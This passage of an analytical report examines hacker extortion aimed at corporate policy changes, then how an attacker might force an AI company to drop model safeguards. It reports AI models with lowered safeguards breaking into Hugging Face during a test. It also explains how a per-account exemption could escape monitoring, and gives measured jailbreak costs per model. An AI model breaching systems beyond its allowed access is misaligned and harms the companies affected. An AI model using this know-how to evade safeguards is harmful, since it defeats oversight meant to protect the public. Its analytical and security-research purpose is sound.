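The charges had by then infuriated Reddit's users. Independent developers relied on the API for apps that many people preferred to Reddit's own. The developer of one, Apollo, estimated that the new prices would cost him $20 million a year. Volunteer moderators closed up to 8,000 of the site's forums in protest, according to Engadget's *Reddit hackers demand $4.5 million and API changes*.

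Reddit announced the charges in April, two months after the theft, so they cannot have been BlackCat's reason for breaking in. Callow thought that the gang didn't care about them. In remarks to CNN, repeated in Entrepreneur's *'We Expect to Leak the Data'* (2023), he suggested that it wanted to show future victims how much continuing harm it could do, so that they would pay. BlackCat's post supports his view. The gang wrote that it was "very confident" Reddit would not pay and that it expected to leak the data, which it would be unlikely to say if it hoped to change Reddit's policy.

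Reddit confirmed that the threat concerned the February break-in but did not say whether it would pay. It introduced the charges on 1 July as planned, and Apollo shut down. It is unclear whether BlackCat published the 80 gigabytes.

The demand may have hurt the users who wanted lower prices. Reddit could have presented a price cut before 17 June as listening to its users, but a later cut would also have looked like a concession to criminals.

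### CyberLeek and *Grand Theft Auto VI*

In August 2026, a person or group called CyberLeek began posting stolen footage of *Grand Theft Auto VI*, an eagerly awaited game developed by Rockstar Games, a week before the official preview. Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two Interactive, planned to sell the game without a disc. *GTA 6 Gets Leaked Again* (Parreno, 2026) reports that the leaker wrote in a manifesto that publishers should offer physical copies for pre-order or take no pre-orders at all.

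At first this was more a protest with stolen material than extortion. CyberLeek said what publishers should do and kept leaking, while also making money. The leaker had launched a cryptocurrency token, and *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the stolen videos carried a watermark with a link for buying it. Advertisers could buy space on future leaks. Anyone who wanted to talk to CyberLeek had to pay $165,000 first, according to *GTA 6 Leaker Now Charges $165K To Make Contact* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

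CyberLeek then issued an explicit ultimatum on the weekend of 10 October, threatening to publish a working copy of the whole story mode if the token's total market value reached $30 million. VGC's *Group threatens to leak 'full' GTA 6 build* (2026) quotes the message: "Take-Two gets one way out: physical disks and a public apology." Lilly (2026) notes in *GTA 6 Leaker Guns For Take-Two With Disc And Apology Ultimatum* that the message set no deadline, though the game was due out on 19 November.

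The terms were strange because token buyers decided when the leak would happen. Every fan who wanted to see the stolen game had a reason to buy, and every purchase pushed the token's price towards the level that would trigger the leak. CyberLeek stood to earn more if Take-Two refused to make discs, because an agreement would have forced it to call off the leak that gave the token much of its appeal.

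Take-Two went to court for subpoenas to make Discord, Google, Microsoft and X identify the people behind the accounts, and said nothing to the press. By late August, judges had granted all the subpoenas except the one against Google. Take-Two's lawyers later said the investigation was "evolving rapidly".

When the game came out on 19 November, Take-Two had not publicly offered discs or an apology in response to the threat. That day CyberLeek posted what it described as a nearly complete Xbox version. Park (2026), in *Cyberleek drops what they claim is a near-complete GTA 6 Xbox build*, gives its size as about 200 gigabytes. The version lacked the executable, the file that starts the game. CyberLeek promised to release the executable on 23 November, or sooner if the token reached $15 million, half the October figure. As Parreno (2026) describes these terms in *Cyberleek Is Leaking GTA 6's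 XBOX Build*, they left Take-Two no way to prevent the release. One person who examined the files thought they came from an older version than the one on sale, and another said that more than the executable was missing. It is unclear whether the executable ever appeared.

Even a disc edition would be poor evidence that the threat had worked, because discs were already expected by some two months before the first leak. *GTA 6 could get a physical disc release* (McCrae, 2026) reported a rumour in June that they would follow about a month after the launch.

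The manifesto did not impress security researchers. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Kapko that people who talk about principle while running a business on the side usually say what they think will please an audience. Those most sympathetic to the stated cause also rejected CyberLeek. Stop Killing Games, a consumer campaign against publishers that make old games unplayable, called illegal methods "unacceptable", according to GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 leakers called out by Stop Killing Games*.

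### Sony Pictures, Ashley Madison and Google

Sony Pictures is the only company in this group that changed its plans. In November 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped thousands of its computers and began publishing unreleased films, salaries and executives' emails. A message to executives a few days earlier had asked for money. In December the hackers told Sony to stop the release of *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un.

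On 16 December 2014 the hackers threatened violence against cinemas that showed Sony's film *The Interview* and reminded the public of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The largest American cinema chains pulled out, and the next day Sony cancelled the Christmas release. In a private email to Sony's executives, the hackers called the decision wise and demanded that Sony never release the film in any form. President Obama said publicly that Sony had made a mistake. Michael Lynton, the studio's chief executive, replied that the studio had not given in and that the cinemas had left it with nowhere to show the film.

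Sony reversed its decision within a week. It put the film online on 24 December and opened it in about 300 independent cinemas the following day, and nobody attacked the cinemas. The FBI blamed the North Korean government for the hack, but North Korea denied involvement.

In July 2015, hackers calling themselves the Impact Team, who had broken into Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, told its owner, Avid Life Media, to shut it and a sister site permanently. Otherwise, they would publish the records of every customer. They accused the company of charging users $19 to delete their profiles and then keeping some of their details. Avid Life kept both sites open and made deletion free. In August the Impact Team released data on more than 30 million accounts. Blackmailers contacted people in the files and the chief executive resigned, but Ashley Madison stayed in business.

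Around the start of September 2025, the gang that now calls itself Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters threatened to leak Google's data unless the company fired two members of its security staff and stopped investigating the gang. The gang had previously copied business contact details from a Google customer database but showed no proof that it held anything more serious. Google announced no dismissals, and one of the two employees was still speaking publicly for its security business weeks later.

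### The cases compared

| Target | Leverage | Demand | Company's public answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | Stolen files, wiped computers, threats of violence against cinemas | Money, then withdrawal of a film | Cancelled the release, then reversed the decision | The film came out online and in independent cinemas |
| Ashley Madison, 2015 | Stolen customer records | Permanent closure of two sites | Refused, but made deletion of profiles free | The hackers published the records and the site survived |
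| Nvidia, 2022 | Stolen chip designs, source code and staff credentials | Apparently money, then removal of the mining limiter, then open-source drivers | Confirmed the theft and did not mention the demands | The limiter stayed and the hackers leaked part of the data |
| Reddit, 2023 | Stolen documents and code | $4.5 million, then also withdrawal of API charges | Confirmed the break-in and did not say whether it would pay | The charges took effect and the fate of the data is unclear |
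| OpenAI, 2023–24 | Outages of ChatGPT | Admission of the attack, then dismissal of an employee and changes to the model's answers | Acknowledged an attack and did not discuss the later demands | No known concession, and arrests ended the campaign |
| Google, 2025 | Threat to leak data, without proof of holding much | Dismissal of two security staff and an end to an investigation | Announced no change | No known concession |
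| Take-Two, 2026 | Stolen copy of an unreleased game | Physical discs and an apology | Silence in public and subpoenas in court | The game launched as planned and the leaker posted an incomplete copy |

### Whether the attackers wanted what they asked for

The Impact Team's demand appears the most sincere. As far as anyone knows, it never asked for money, and when Avid Life refused to close the sites, the group gave away data it could have sold. The demands from BlackCat and CyberLeek appear the least sincere. BlackCat attached its demand to a ransom note four months after the theft, and CyberLeek made its threat depend on the price of a token it was promoting.

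A group that asks for money may still want the change it demands, though. The Guardians of Peace asked for money too, and if the FBI is right about who they were, they certainly wanted the film stopped. The gang that threatened Google would have benefited directly if the company had dropped its investigation, but it had so little to back up its threat that it may have been mostly taunting the company. Anonymous Sudan and Lapsus$ are hard to classify because both seem to have cared somewhat about what they asked for and a great deal about being noticed.

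The policy demand was probably sincere in two of the seven cases and probably a way to get publicity in two. In the remaining three, it could have been either. Giving more weight to Anonymous Sudan's politics would raise the number of sincere cases to three, which is a large change with so few cases.

A company receiving such a demand has a practical reason to care whether the attacker is sincere. An attacker who mostly wants attention gets it from the demand itself, so complying may not end the threat and refusing may not bring the worst of the threatened harm. A sincere attacker has more reason to stop after a concession and to punish a refusal. The cases loosely fit this pattern, since the Impact Team carried out its threat in full and Lapsus$ let its deadline pass. But Anonymous Sudan kept attacking for months, and it is risky to infer a rule from a handful of attackers who had little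 in common.

### Whether any company conceded

Only Sony visibly did what the attackers wanted, and only for about a week. The stolen data probably didn't cause even that, because the hackers had been publishing Sony's secrets for about three weeks and the release was still going ahead. Then they threatened cinema audiences. The cinema chains, which had their own customers to protect, refused to show the film, and the release collapsed. Sony depended on the chains, but they had much less reason than Sony to stand by the film. A company's decision never to give in may therefore not be enough if its partners haven't made the same decision.

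Several smaller changes came close to what attackers wanted. Avid Life made profile deletion free, which addressed the Impact Team's complaint but did not meet its demand. OpenAI acknowledged a denial-of-service attack, and the employee whom Anonymous Sudan wanted fired apologised. Each action also had an ordinary reason. Customers worried about their privacy would have wanted free deletion, and users wanted to know why ChatGPT was down. Even with a complete list of demands and subsequent changes, an outsider could not tell which changes the threats had caused.

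### Concessions that nobody hears about

An attacker may publish its demand to increase the pressure on a company that refuses. BlackCat did this only after Reddit had ignored two private messages. If Reddit had quietly agreed in April, the demand might never have become public. Concessions are therefore probably missing from the table more often than refusals.

If Sony counts as a concession and the other six cases as refusals, about 14% of the known companies gave in. But if a refusal is *k* times as likely as a concession to become public, each known concession represents *k* times as many actual cases as each known refusal, and the estimated true share is *k* / (*k* + 6). That share is 25% if *k* is 2, 50% if *k* is 6, and more than 60% if *k* is 10. Nobody knows *k*, so the table can't support any claim about how often companies give in.

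The small number of cases would be a problem even if every case became public. If one company in five conceded, a random sample of seven would contain no concessions about 21% of the time. These seven are also far from random, since they include some of the most famous companies in the world, which reporters watch closely.

Two things suggest that *k* is not enormous. First, companies also keep quiet about demands they ignore, and these unseen refusals lower the estimate. For example, some executives received emails from Lapsus$ or a similar gang, did nothing and suffered no consequences. Their case became known only through a government inquiry, which didn't name their company. Second, attackers who want fame would be unlikely to keep a victory secret. Anonymous Sudan would surely have told its subscribers if OpenAI had fired someone on its orders.

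Hidden concessions are most likely when the attacker wants only the change, not publicity, as a competitor or a foreign government might. The change must also be hard for outsiders to trace. Discs in shops and a cancelled premiere are impossible to hide, and thousands of developers would have noticed if Reddit had dropped its charges. A company could more easily give another reason for reassigning an employee, abandoning an investigation or adjusting a chatbot's answers. Attackers demanded changes of these kinds from Google and OpenAI, so the absence of a known concession is weaker evidence of refusal in those two cases than it is for Nvidia or Reddit.

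## Why a demand for a lasting change is hard to enforce

In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling used the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, because "deterrence" covered threats meant to stop someone from acting and "coercion" covered both. He was thinking about blockades and nuclear crises, but criminals who want a company to change its product face many of the same difficulties. These difficulties help explain why the campaigns against Nvidia, Reddit and OpenAI achieved so little.

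Someone who wants to deter an enemy can lay a minefield and wait, but compelling an enemy requires acting first and setting a deadline. The victim can't comply if the deadline is too short, and doesn't need to if it is too long. The demand also has to be specific. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far.

An attacker who has stolen a company's files often gains little by publishing them once the company has refused, because publication attracts the police and makes the files harder to sell. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes the general problem that someone making a threat may have no reason to carry it out, and so has to create a reason that the victim can see. One way is to stake a reputation on carrying it out. A ransomware gang with many other victims can plausibly argue that letting one of them off would cost it money from the rest.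 A group that appears once, for one cause, can't make that argument, though Schelling allows that a convincing desire for revenge might work instead.

The victim must also believe that complying will end the matter. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener thinks that standing still will prevent the shot. A person who orders an opponent back a mile has to convince the opponent that they won't then demand a second mile. Schelling thought this was hard to show in advance without a long record of keeping one's word. Lapsus$ had no such record, and it made a further demand of Nvidia within about a day of the first.

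Companies can make believable promises to each other because each can sue the other. Schelling points out that the "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden, lets a firm borrow money or sign a contract. But no court will enforce a deal between a company and its extortionist. Schelling describes a similar problem for a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but has no way to make sure the prisoner keeps quiet. When the demand is for a lasting change, both parties have this problem, because the attacker can't prove that it will keep the files private and the company can't prove that it will leave the change in place.

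### Threats that work once and threats that renew

Schelling's example of a weak compellent threat is a person who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves. Nobody believes the threat until the bomb is in the air, and by then it can't influence anyone. A threat to leak a whole archive has the same weakness, because the company may doubt it until the leak happens, when the attacker has nothing left to bargain with.

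Stolen data also becomes less useful as leverage over time. Staff change their passwords, new chips replace the ones in the stolen designs, and a stolen copy of an unreleased game threatens its publisher much less once the game is on sale. A company that gave in could wait for this and then restore the restriction.

Publishing the files in instalments helps the attacker a little. Schelling recommends breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, because carrying out the first few shows that the rest are coming. But each instalment leaves the attacker with fewer unpublished files to threaten with.

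He concluded that anyone who demands continuing good behaviour needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that can be repeated. In one of his examples, Britain's air force bombed the villages of Arab tribes and then demanded hostages as well as a fine, partly so that the British could enforce the agreement without bombing again.

An attacker that can take a service offline can do it again whenever the company restores the restriction, and can stop when the company gives in. This resembles Schelling's observation that a landlord removes tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to throw them out. But to keep up the pressure, the attacker has to keep its servers running and avoid arrest, and each attack gives the company another chance to learn how to filter the traffic.

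Threats against staff are the easiest to renew, because a text message is enough to make one and a company that has repaired its network still can't change where its engineers live. Stolen data can supply the details for such threats. In September 2026 a group called ShinyHunters said it had taken two to three terabytes of data from the FBI, including employees' addresses and the names of their spouses. *FBI Hackers Say They Won’t Publish Massive Trove of FBI Employee Data* (Cox, 2026) reports that the group sent journalists the personal details of an agent who it said was investigating it. Criminals in the same circles had earlier used hacked phone data to track and harass FBI agents. Whoever holds a list like this can keep frightening the people on it for years, even after publishing it.

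A company that can reverse a change has some protection, because a far-sighted attacker will see that the concession may not last. Schelling notes that people who cannot make an enforceable promise may be harder to extort, and he cites the secret ballot. Coercing a voter is of little use if he can't prove how he voted. A software company that can issue another update next month is in a similar position, unless the attacker demands something permanent.

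### When conceding costs the company less

Suppose a company cares only about its own losses. Six quantities matter:

- *L* is the loss to the company if the attacker carries out the threat.
- *p* is the chance that the attacker does so after the company refuses.
- *q* is the chance that the attacker does so even after the company concedes.
- *c* is what the change costs the company each month.
- *T* is the number of months for which the company keeps the change.
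- *F* is the expected cost of later demands that the concession invites.

Refusing has an expected cost of *pL*. Conceding has an expected cost of *cT* + *F* + *qL*, because the company pays for the change, attracts more demands and may still suffer the threatened harm. Conceding is therefore cheaper when

*cT* + *F* < (*p* − *q*)*L*

The left side is the price of the concession, and the right side is the expected loss it avoids. The table gives an example. Its figures, and those in the variations that follow, are invented. In the first row, *L* is $100 million, *p* is 0.7, *q* is 0.4, *c* is $2 million, *T* is 12 and *F* is $10 million. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

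| Case | Price of the concession | Expected loss avoided | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $34 million | $30 million | Refuse |
| No later demands (*F* = 0) | $24 million | $30 million | Concede |
| Change kept for six months (*T* = 6) | $22 million | $30 million | Concede |
| Promise worth less (*q* = 0.6) | $34 million | $10 million | Refuse |
| Larger threatened loss (*L* = $200 million) | $34 million | $60 million | Concede |

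With the starting figures, the decision depends on *F*, the cost of later demands. The company should concede if *F* is below $6 million and refuse if it is above. But *F* is the hardest number for a company to estimate, because it depends on what strangers will conclude from the concession. A visible product change probably makes *F* larger than a private payment would.

A large threatened loss does not by itself justify conceding. If the attacker is as likely to publish after a concession as after a refusal, *p* equals *q*, the right side is zero, and the company gains nothing by conceding, however large *L* is. The insurer Resilience's estimates for ransoms put the gap between *p* and *q* at only about ten percentage points. With that gap and the starting figures, *L* would have to exceed $340 million before conceding made sense.

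The six-month row looks attractive because it assumes that the attacker does nothing when the company restores the restriction. If an early reversal raised *q* to 0.6, conceding would cost $22 million and avoid an expected loss of only $10 million. *T* and *q* are therefore linked, and the strength of the link depends on the attacker's leverage.

Suppose the company concedes anyway and reconsiders after a year. Keeping the change for another year costs $24 million, and *F* no longer matters if other attackers know that the company gave in. If the stolen files have lost half their value as a threat, *L* is now $50 million. At the original odds, keeping the change avoids an expected loss of $15 million, which is less than it costs, so the company should restore the restriction. If the attacker can instead cause outages as damaging as before, keeping the change still avoids an expected loss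 of $30 million, so the company should keep it.

### Losses that fall on other people

Dropping a safeguard may cost the company little. If *c* falls to $1 million a month and the other starting figures stay the same, conceding costs the company $22 million and avoids an expected loss of $30 million, leaving it $8 million better off. But if outsiders suffer $5 million of harm each month without the safeguard, they lose $60 million over the year. The company and outsiders together are then $52 million worse off because the company chose what was cheaper for itself.

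Lawsuits and regulators can make the company bear part of that $60 million, but they work less well against a small chance of a very large disaster. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of $100 million, yet a company worth $1 billion can't lose much more than $1 billion. The harm may also continue after *T* months, because users keep what they have learned. The company's *F* is too small because it leaves out the demands that other companies will receive once criminals see this one succeed.

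Harm to outsiders can also be a reason to concede. Suppose the stolen files are medical records and publishing them would cost the patients $200 million. Conceding would reduce the patients' expected loss by $60 million, which cancels out the harm done by the missing safeguard. Ashley Madison's customers, whose records the hackers published, had a similar interest in the outcome. Anyone arguing for always refusing has to consider such people, though a large enough danger from the missing safeguard would still outweigh their losses.

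### Bluffs, publicity and rival attackers

The company has to guess *p* and *q*, and the attacker has a strong incentive to mislead it. When ShinyHunters announced the FBI theft, it gave the bureau a week to correct or remove a report that accused the group of exaggerating its claims and threatening victims' families. It then told Cox that it had never planned to publish the data, that the affair was "a marketing campaign to protect our business", and that it had known all along the FBI would never comply.

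Cox and his colleagues had checked a sample covering 5,000 officials and found it genuine, so the group did have data. It is less clear whether the group was bluffing about publishing it. *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the statement followed the arrest of a suspected leader, which could have changed the group's mind. The FBI had no way of knowing that week whether the group would publish. A victim can check samples of stolen files, but they prove only that the attacker has them.

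In the example, suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that the attacker would never publish. Both *p* and *q* then halve, and the expected loss avoided falls from $30 million to $15 million. The possibility of a bluff therefore strengthens the case for refusing. A bluffer also loses little by making a threat, so the threat alone isn't a sign that the attacker is serious.

An attacker who wants publicity may publish whether or not the company concedes. A concession could even encourage publication by giving the story another day in the news, in which case *q* would be higher than *p* and conceding would make things worse. But Schelling observes that "symbolic knuckling under" may be enough when the attacker really wants submission. CyberLeek's demand for a public apology from Take-Two was partly of this kind. An apology is complete once the company has made it, so the attacker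 has no lasting change to enforce and *cT* is close to zero. The company would still have to worry about *F*, because other attackers can also see the apology.

Several attackers may hold the same data, as apparently happened after the theft from Klue. Suppose two groups each independently have a 70% chance of publishing after a refusal and a 40% chance after a concession. If the company refuses both, the chance that at least one publishes is 91%. If it satisfies only one, the chance is 82%, so the concession still costs $34 million but reduces the expected loss by only $9 million. If both groups want the same change, a single concession lowers the chance to 64% and reduces the expected loss by $27 million, which is still less than with one attacker. Opposite demands would be worse, since obeying one group could provoke the other.

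The company could also pretend to comply. Schelling notes that when nobody can observe whether a person has kept a bargain, the bargain may have to depend on something observable, as when a bribed voter is paid only if the politician wins the election. An attacker who demands a chatbot with fewer restrictions would probably check compliance by asking it a few test questions. The company could make the chatbot pass that test while keeping its safeguards in place for everyone else.

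Suppose that pretending costs $2 million, invites the same $10 million in later demands, and has an even chance of fooling the attacker. If the attacker finds out, the chance of publication returns to 70%, which makes the overall chance 55%. At the starting figures, the company's expected loss is then $67 million, compared with $70 million if it refuses and $74 million if it concedes. But an attacker who discovers the trick may be angrier than one who was refused. If discovery raised the chance of publication to 90%, the expected loss from pretending would be $77 million, the highest of the three.

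Pretending to comply also fails if the attackers want the less restricted model for themselves. Unlocking it only for their accounts would pass their test, but it would also give them what they asked for. Pretending would have been nearly useless against Lapsus$, because its demand was so easy to check.

### How often coercion by cyberattack works

*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) adapts four principles of ordinary coercion to cyberattacks between governments. Passchier (2020) lists them as costs and benefits, credibility, communication and reassurance. Hackers' need for secrecy interferes with several of them. An attacker who proves that it is inside a system shows the owner where to look, and one who hides its identity cannot build a reputation for keeping its word.

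States rarely win political concessions by hacking their rivals. A 2019 Cato Institute analysis of 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 found that only 11, or 4%, appeared to have produced even a temporary concession. Most of those 11 were connected with long American counterespionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia. In all 11, the attacking government had also used other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats, so none shows that hacking worked on its own.

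A later version of the same dataset extends to 2020 and contains 433 incidents. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* (2022) reports that 2.8% of them led to concessions, down from 4.5% of the 266 incidents in the previous version. Both percentages come to about 12 incidents, so the later version has 167 more incidents but hardly any more concessions. The researchers also rebuilt the data, so the two versions may not match case by case.

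These percentages probably understate how often deliberate coercion works. Espionage makes up 61% of the 433 incidents, and spies usually try to avoid notice rather than force a policy change. If all 12 or so concessions came from the other incidents, the rate among those incidents is about 7%. That is still low, and the rate among explicit demands is unknown because the published figures don't separate them.

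*Minding the Gap* (Lonergan, 2025) reviews academic research and American policy debates on coercion in cyberspace up to 2024. According to Columbia SIPA's *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* (2026), scholars see serious limits to such coercion, while many US officials and officers remain optimistic about it and overestimate what adversaries can achieve with it. Lonergan found little evidence that it succeeds and suggested reasons why states might try it anyway.

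None of this research measures how often criminals succeed against companies. The dataset excludes criminal incidents, and a government can respond to an attack with sanctions or a counterattack, which a company generally can't. A company may also find it easier to give in quietly. Companies pay ransoms more often than the states in the dataset made concessions, even at the record low of 15% that Coveware reported for data-theft cases. A higher rate would follow from Schelling's argument if a single payment is easier to extract than a lasting change of policy. But the two groups differ in so many other ways that the comparison supports his argument only weakly.

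## What an attacker could demand of an AI company

Most people use the strongest AI models as hosted services, sending requests over the internet to a model that runs on the developer's servers. Several safeguards act on each request, and an extortionist could demand that the company remove any of them. How harmful a concession would be, and how long it would last, depends on which safeguard the extortionist targets.

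No such case is public, so much of what follows is inference from how the systems work, and the times in the table are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | What removing it involves | Time needed | Who would notice | Whether the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Training the model further, or again, on that material | Weeks to months | Research and computing teams, and outsiders who test the model | Yes, by returning to the old model, unless it has published the new one |
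| Refusal training | Retraining the model, or switching to a version without the training | Days to weeks, or hours if such a version exists | Many employees, and soon users | Yes, on the same condition |
| Instructions given to the model | Editing a text | Minutes | Colleagues who review edits, and users if answers change | Yes, in minutes |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Switching them off or making them less sensitive | Minutes | Monitoring staff if the filters are off, perhaps nobody if they are slightly looser | Yes, in minutes |
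| Account checks | Approving a customer who should have failed | Minutes | The few people who handle approvals | Yes, by closing the account |
| Enforcement of usage rules | Ignoring misuse | None | Enforcement staff, and hardly anyone outside | Only partly, if the company also stopped keeping records |

Leaving material out of the training data is the hardest of these safeguards to remove, because the model never learns what the attacker wants it to do. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot took material related to cyberattacks out of the training data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material, and changing filters or instructions cannot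 restore the difference.

But Moonshot evidently trained the unrestricted version too, or it could not have compared the two. If the company kept that version, an extortionist could demand it, and Moonshot could comply within hours. A company that wanted this safeguard to withstand threats would have to avoid making an unrestricted version or delete it after testing.

Refusal training is also part of the weights, so removing it means changing or replacing the model. Again, the company may already have a version with fewer safeguards, because developers test what their models can do without some of them. In July 2026, OpenAI models got onto the internet during such a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models were running with lowered safeguards. OpenAI's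 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to a "highly capable, internal-only research model". An extortionist who had read about such models could demand access to one.

The company places written instructions for the model before every conversation. Anyone with edit access can change the model's behaviour in minutes, as happened at xAI, now SpaceXAI, when someone altered the instructions for its chatbot Grok without authorisation. Removing the instructions is probably the least useful demand for an attacker, because a model with refusal training still refuses many requests without them.

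Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research group FAR.AI, recommends also checking the model's hidden reasoning and internal signals. It attributes the best safeguards tested to more than a year of development. A company can switch off such safeguards in minutes, but anyone watching the number of blocked requests would see it drop sharply.

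Making the filters slightly less sensitive would attract less attention than removing them, and the change would have an innocent explanation, because filters also block people with good reasons to ask. For example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's security team tried to use Anthropic's Claude models to analyse a break-in at the company. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands.

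Account checks establish who a customer is and what they may use, and enforcement means looking for misuse and banning the accounts responsible. An employee can waive a check or ignore an account without changing the model. The company can start enforcing its rules again at any time, but if it stopped keeping records in the meantime, it could never find out what the exempt customers did.

### Five possible demands

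An attacker could demand that the company remove its safeguards for everyone. This demand is the closest to what Lapsus$ wanted from Nvidia, and it would quickly draw in governments. In 2026 the US government considered limiting foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Claims Journal reports that officials decided against it after the company added safeguards. A company that dropped its safeguards under threat might lose more from limits on foreign access than from a leak of its files.

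An attacker could make a less conspicuous demand by asking for an exemption for a single account. The company would turn off the filters for that account and stop reviewing its activity. The model would still be trained to refuse some requests, so a complete exemption would also require sending the account's requests to a less restricted version of the model.

Some AI companies run restricted-access programmes that let vetted security professionals or scientists use a model with fewer safeguards. An attacker could demand that the company accept an application from a front organisation. The company wouldn't need to build anything new, and the approval would look like any other. However, the access might be narrower than the attacker wanted, and the company may watch these customers more closely than ordinary ones.

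The attacker could also demand that the company publish the model's weights or hand them over in secret. The company could never undo this, so the attacker would have no need to keep enforcing the demand. It would also be the most expensive demand for the company to meet. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a closed model, whose weights stay with the company, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that sells access to its best model would probably let the attacker leak almost any other secret before it gave up the weights.

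Some criminals might want the company to stop banning or investigating their accounts rather than change the model. This demand has the clearest precedent, because the gang that threatened Google in 2025 wanted it to drop an investigation. The demand would be most useful to people who can already get around the safeguards, because they could still lose their accounts or be arrested after an investigation.

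### Why a quiet exemption is worth more than public removal

An attacker would probably gain more from a private exemption than from the removal of a safeguard for everyone, though this is inference and no public case tests it. If a company removed the safeguard for everyone, every rival criminal would benefit too, and potential victims and the police would know what to prepare for. Public pressure would probably force the company to restore the safeguard before long. An exemption would give the attacker an advantage over competitors, and nobody else outside the company would know to complain.

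The company would also find an exemption easier to grant than a product change. In the invented example used earlier, the company refused to change its product because the change cost $34 million and conceding avoided an expected loss of only $30 million. Suppose a secret exemption costs only $50,000 a month and, because few people hear about it, leads to only $3 million in later demands. Over a year, the company pays $3.6 million to avoid the $30 million loss. Even if discovery would cost another $100 million in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, the exemption is still cheaper than refusing as long as the chance of discovery is below about 26%.

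Exempting an attacker from a safeguard affects far fewer accounts than removing it for everyone, but the harm to outsiders may not shrink in proportion. Most people who could misuse the model after a public removal don't want to, whereas someone who extorts an exemption has already committed a serious crime to get it.

An exemption for a single account is also hard to detect. If a service receives 100 million requests a day and its filters block one in a thousand, switching off the filters would cut the number of blocks from 100,000 a day to zero. Exempting an account that sends 500 dangerous requests a day would change that number by at most half a per cent, which is probably less than its normal daily variation. The totals would look normal, so someone would have to check the list of exempt accounts to find the exemption.

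Still, an exemption leaves the attacker exposed. The requests all pass through the company's servers, so the company could read them, share them with the police, deliberately give wrong answers or end the exemption once the attacker relies on it. The account's users would leave behind network addresses and perhaps payment details. Several employees might also have to keep the exemption secret. A criminal worried about these risks would prefer the model's weights, but would then need hardware to run them.

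### Easier ways to get the same help

Jailbreaking is often easier than extortion and less likely to end in arrest, but how much easier depends on the model. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues measured how much it costs to jailbreak four companies' leading models.

The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They then generated 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and an experienced tester put together another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests per domain. If a combination worked at least half the time, they retested it on 24 others, and they ran only those that passed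 both rounds on the full set.

Sixty-three of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 were universal jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timm and colleagues also estimated how much an attacker would spend on queries to find one universal jailbreak by random search. They multiplied the price of a query by the number of combinations the attacker would have to try and the number of queries per combination, then corrected for near-duplicate combinations.

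| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

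An attacker who didn't mind which domain the jailbreak worked in would pay even less, about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker would have to spend to find a working combination. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working ones is probably below about three in 1,000. There may be no working combinations, and a larger test that also found none would have produced a higher figure.

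The other prices are also rough. They are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and knows to discard weak combinations after a few queries. Without that early screening, the cost rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between about $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini, in the four domains where the researchers found jailbreaks. The formula also leaves out bans, although a company that noticed hundreds of attempts to get bomb-making advice might well close the account. This is one reason an attacker might demand an end to bans.

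Some of the study's other limits make jailbreaking look harder than it is. The researchers left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which can be particularly effective against well-defended models. Their scoring software also missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. They didn't test whether the answers were correct. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions they tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

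Someone who can get a good enough answer from Grok for about $100 has no reason to extort SpaceXAI or Anthropic for it. Extortion makes sense only for help that the less protected models can't give. Biology may be such a case, because the random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models. But the scoring software missed a third of the successes in biology, more than in any other domain, so the search may have overlooked some. Biology is also one of the domains where removing a safeguard could do the most harm.

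#### Open models and stolen access

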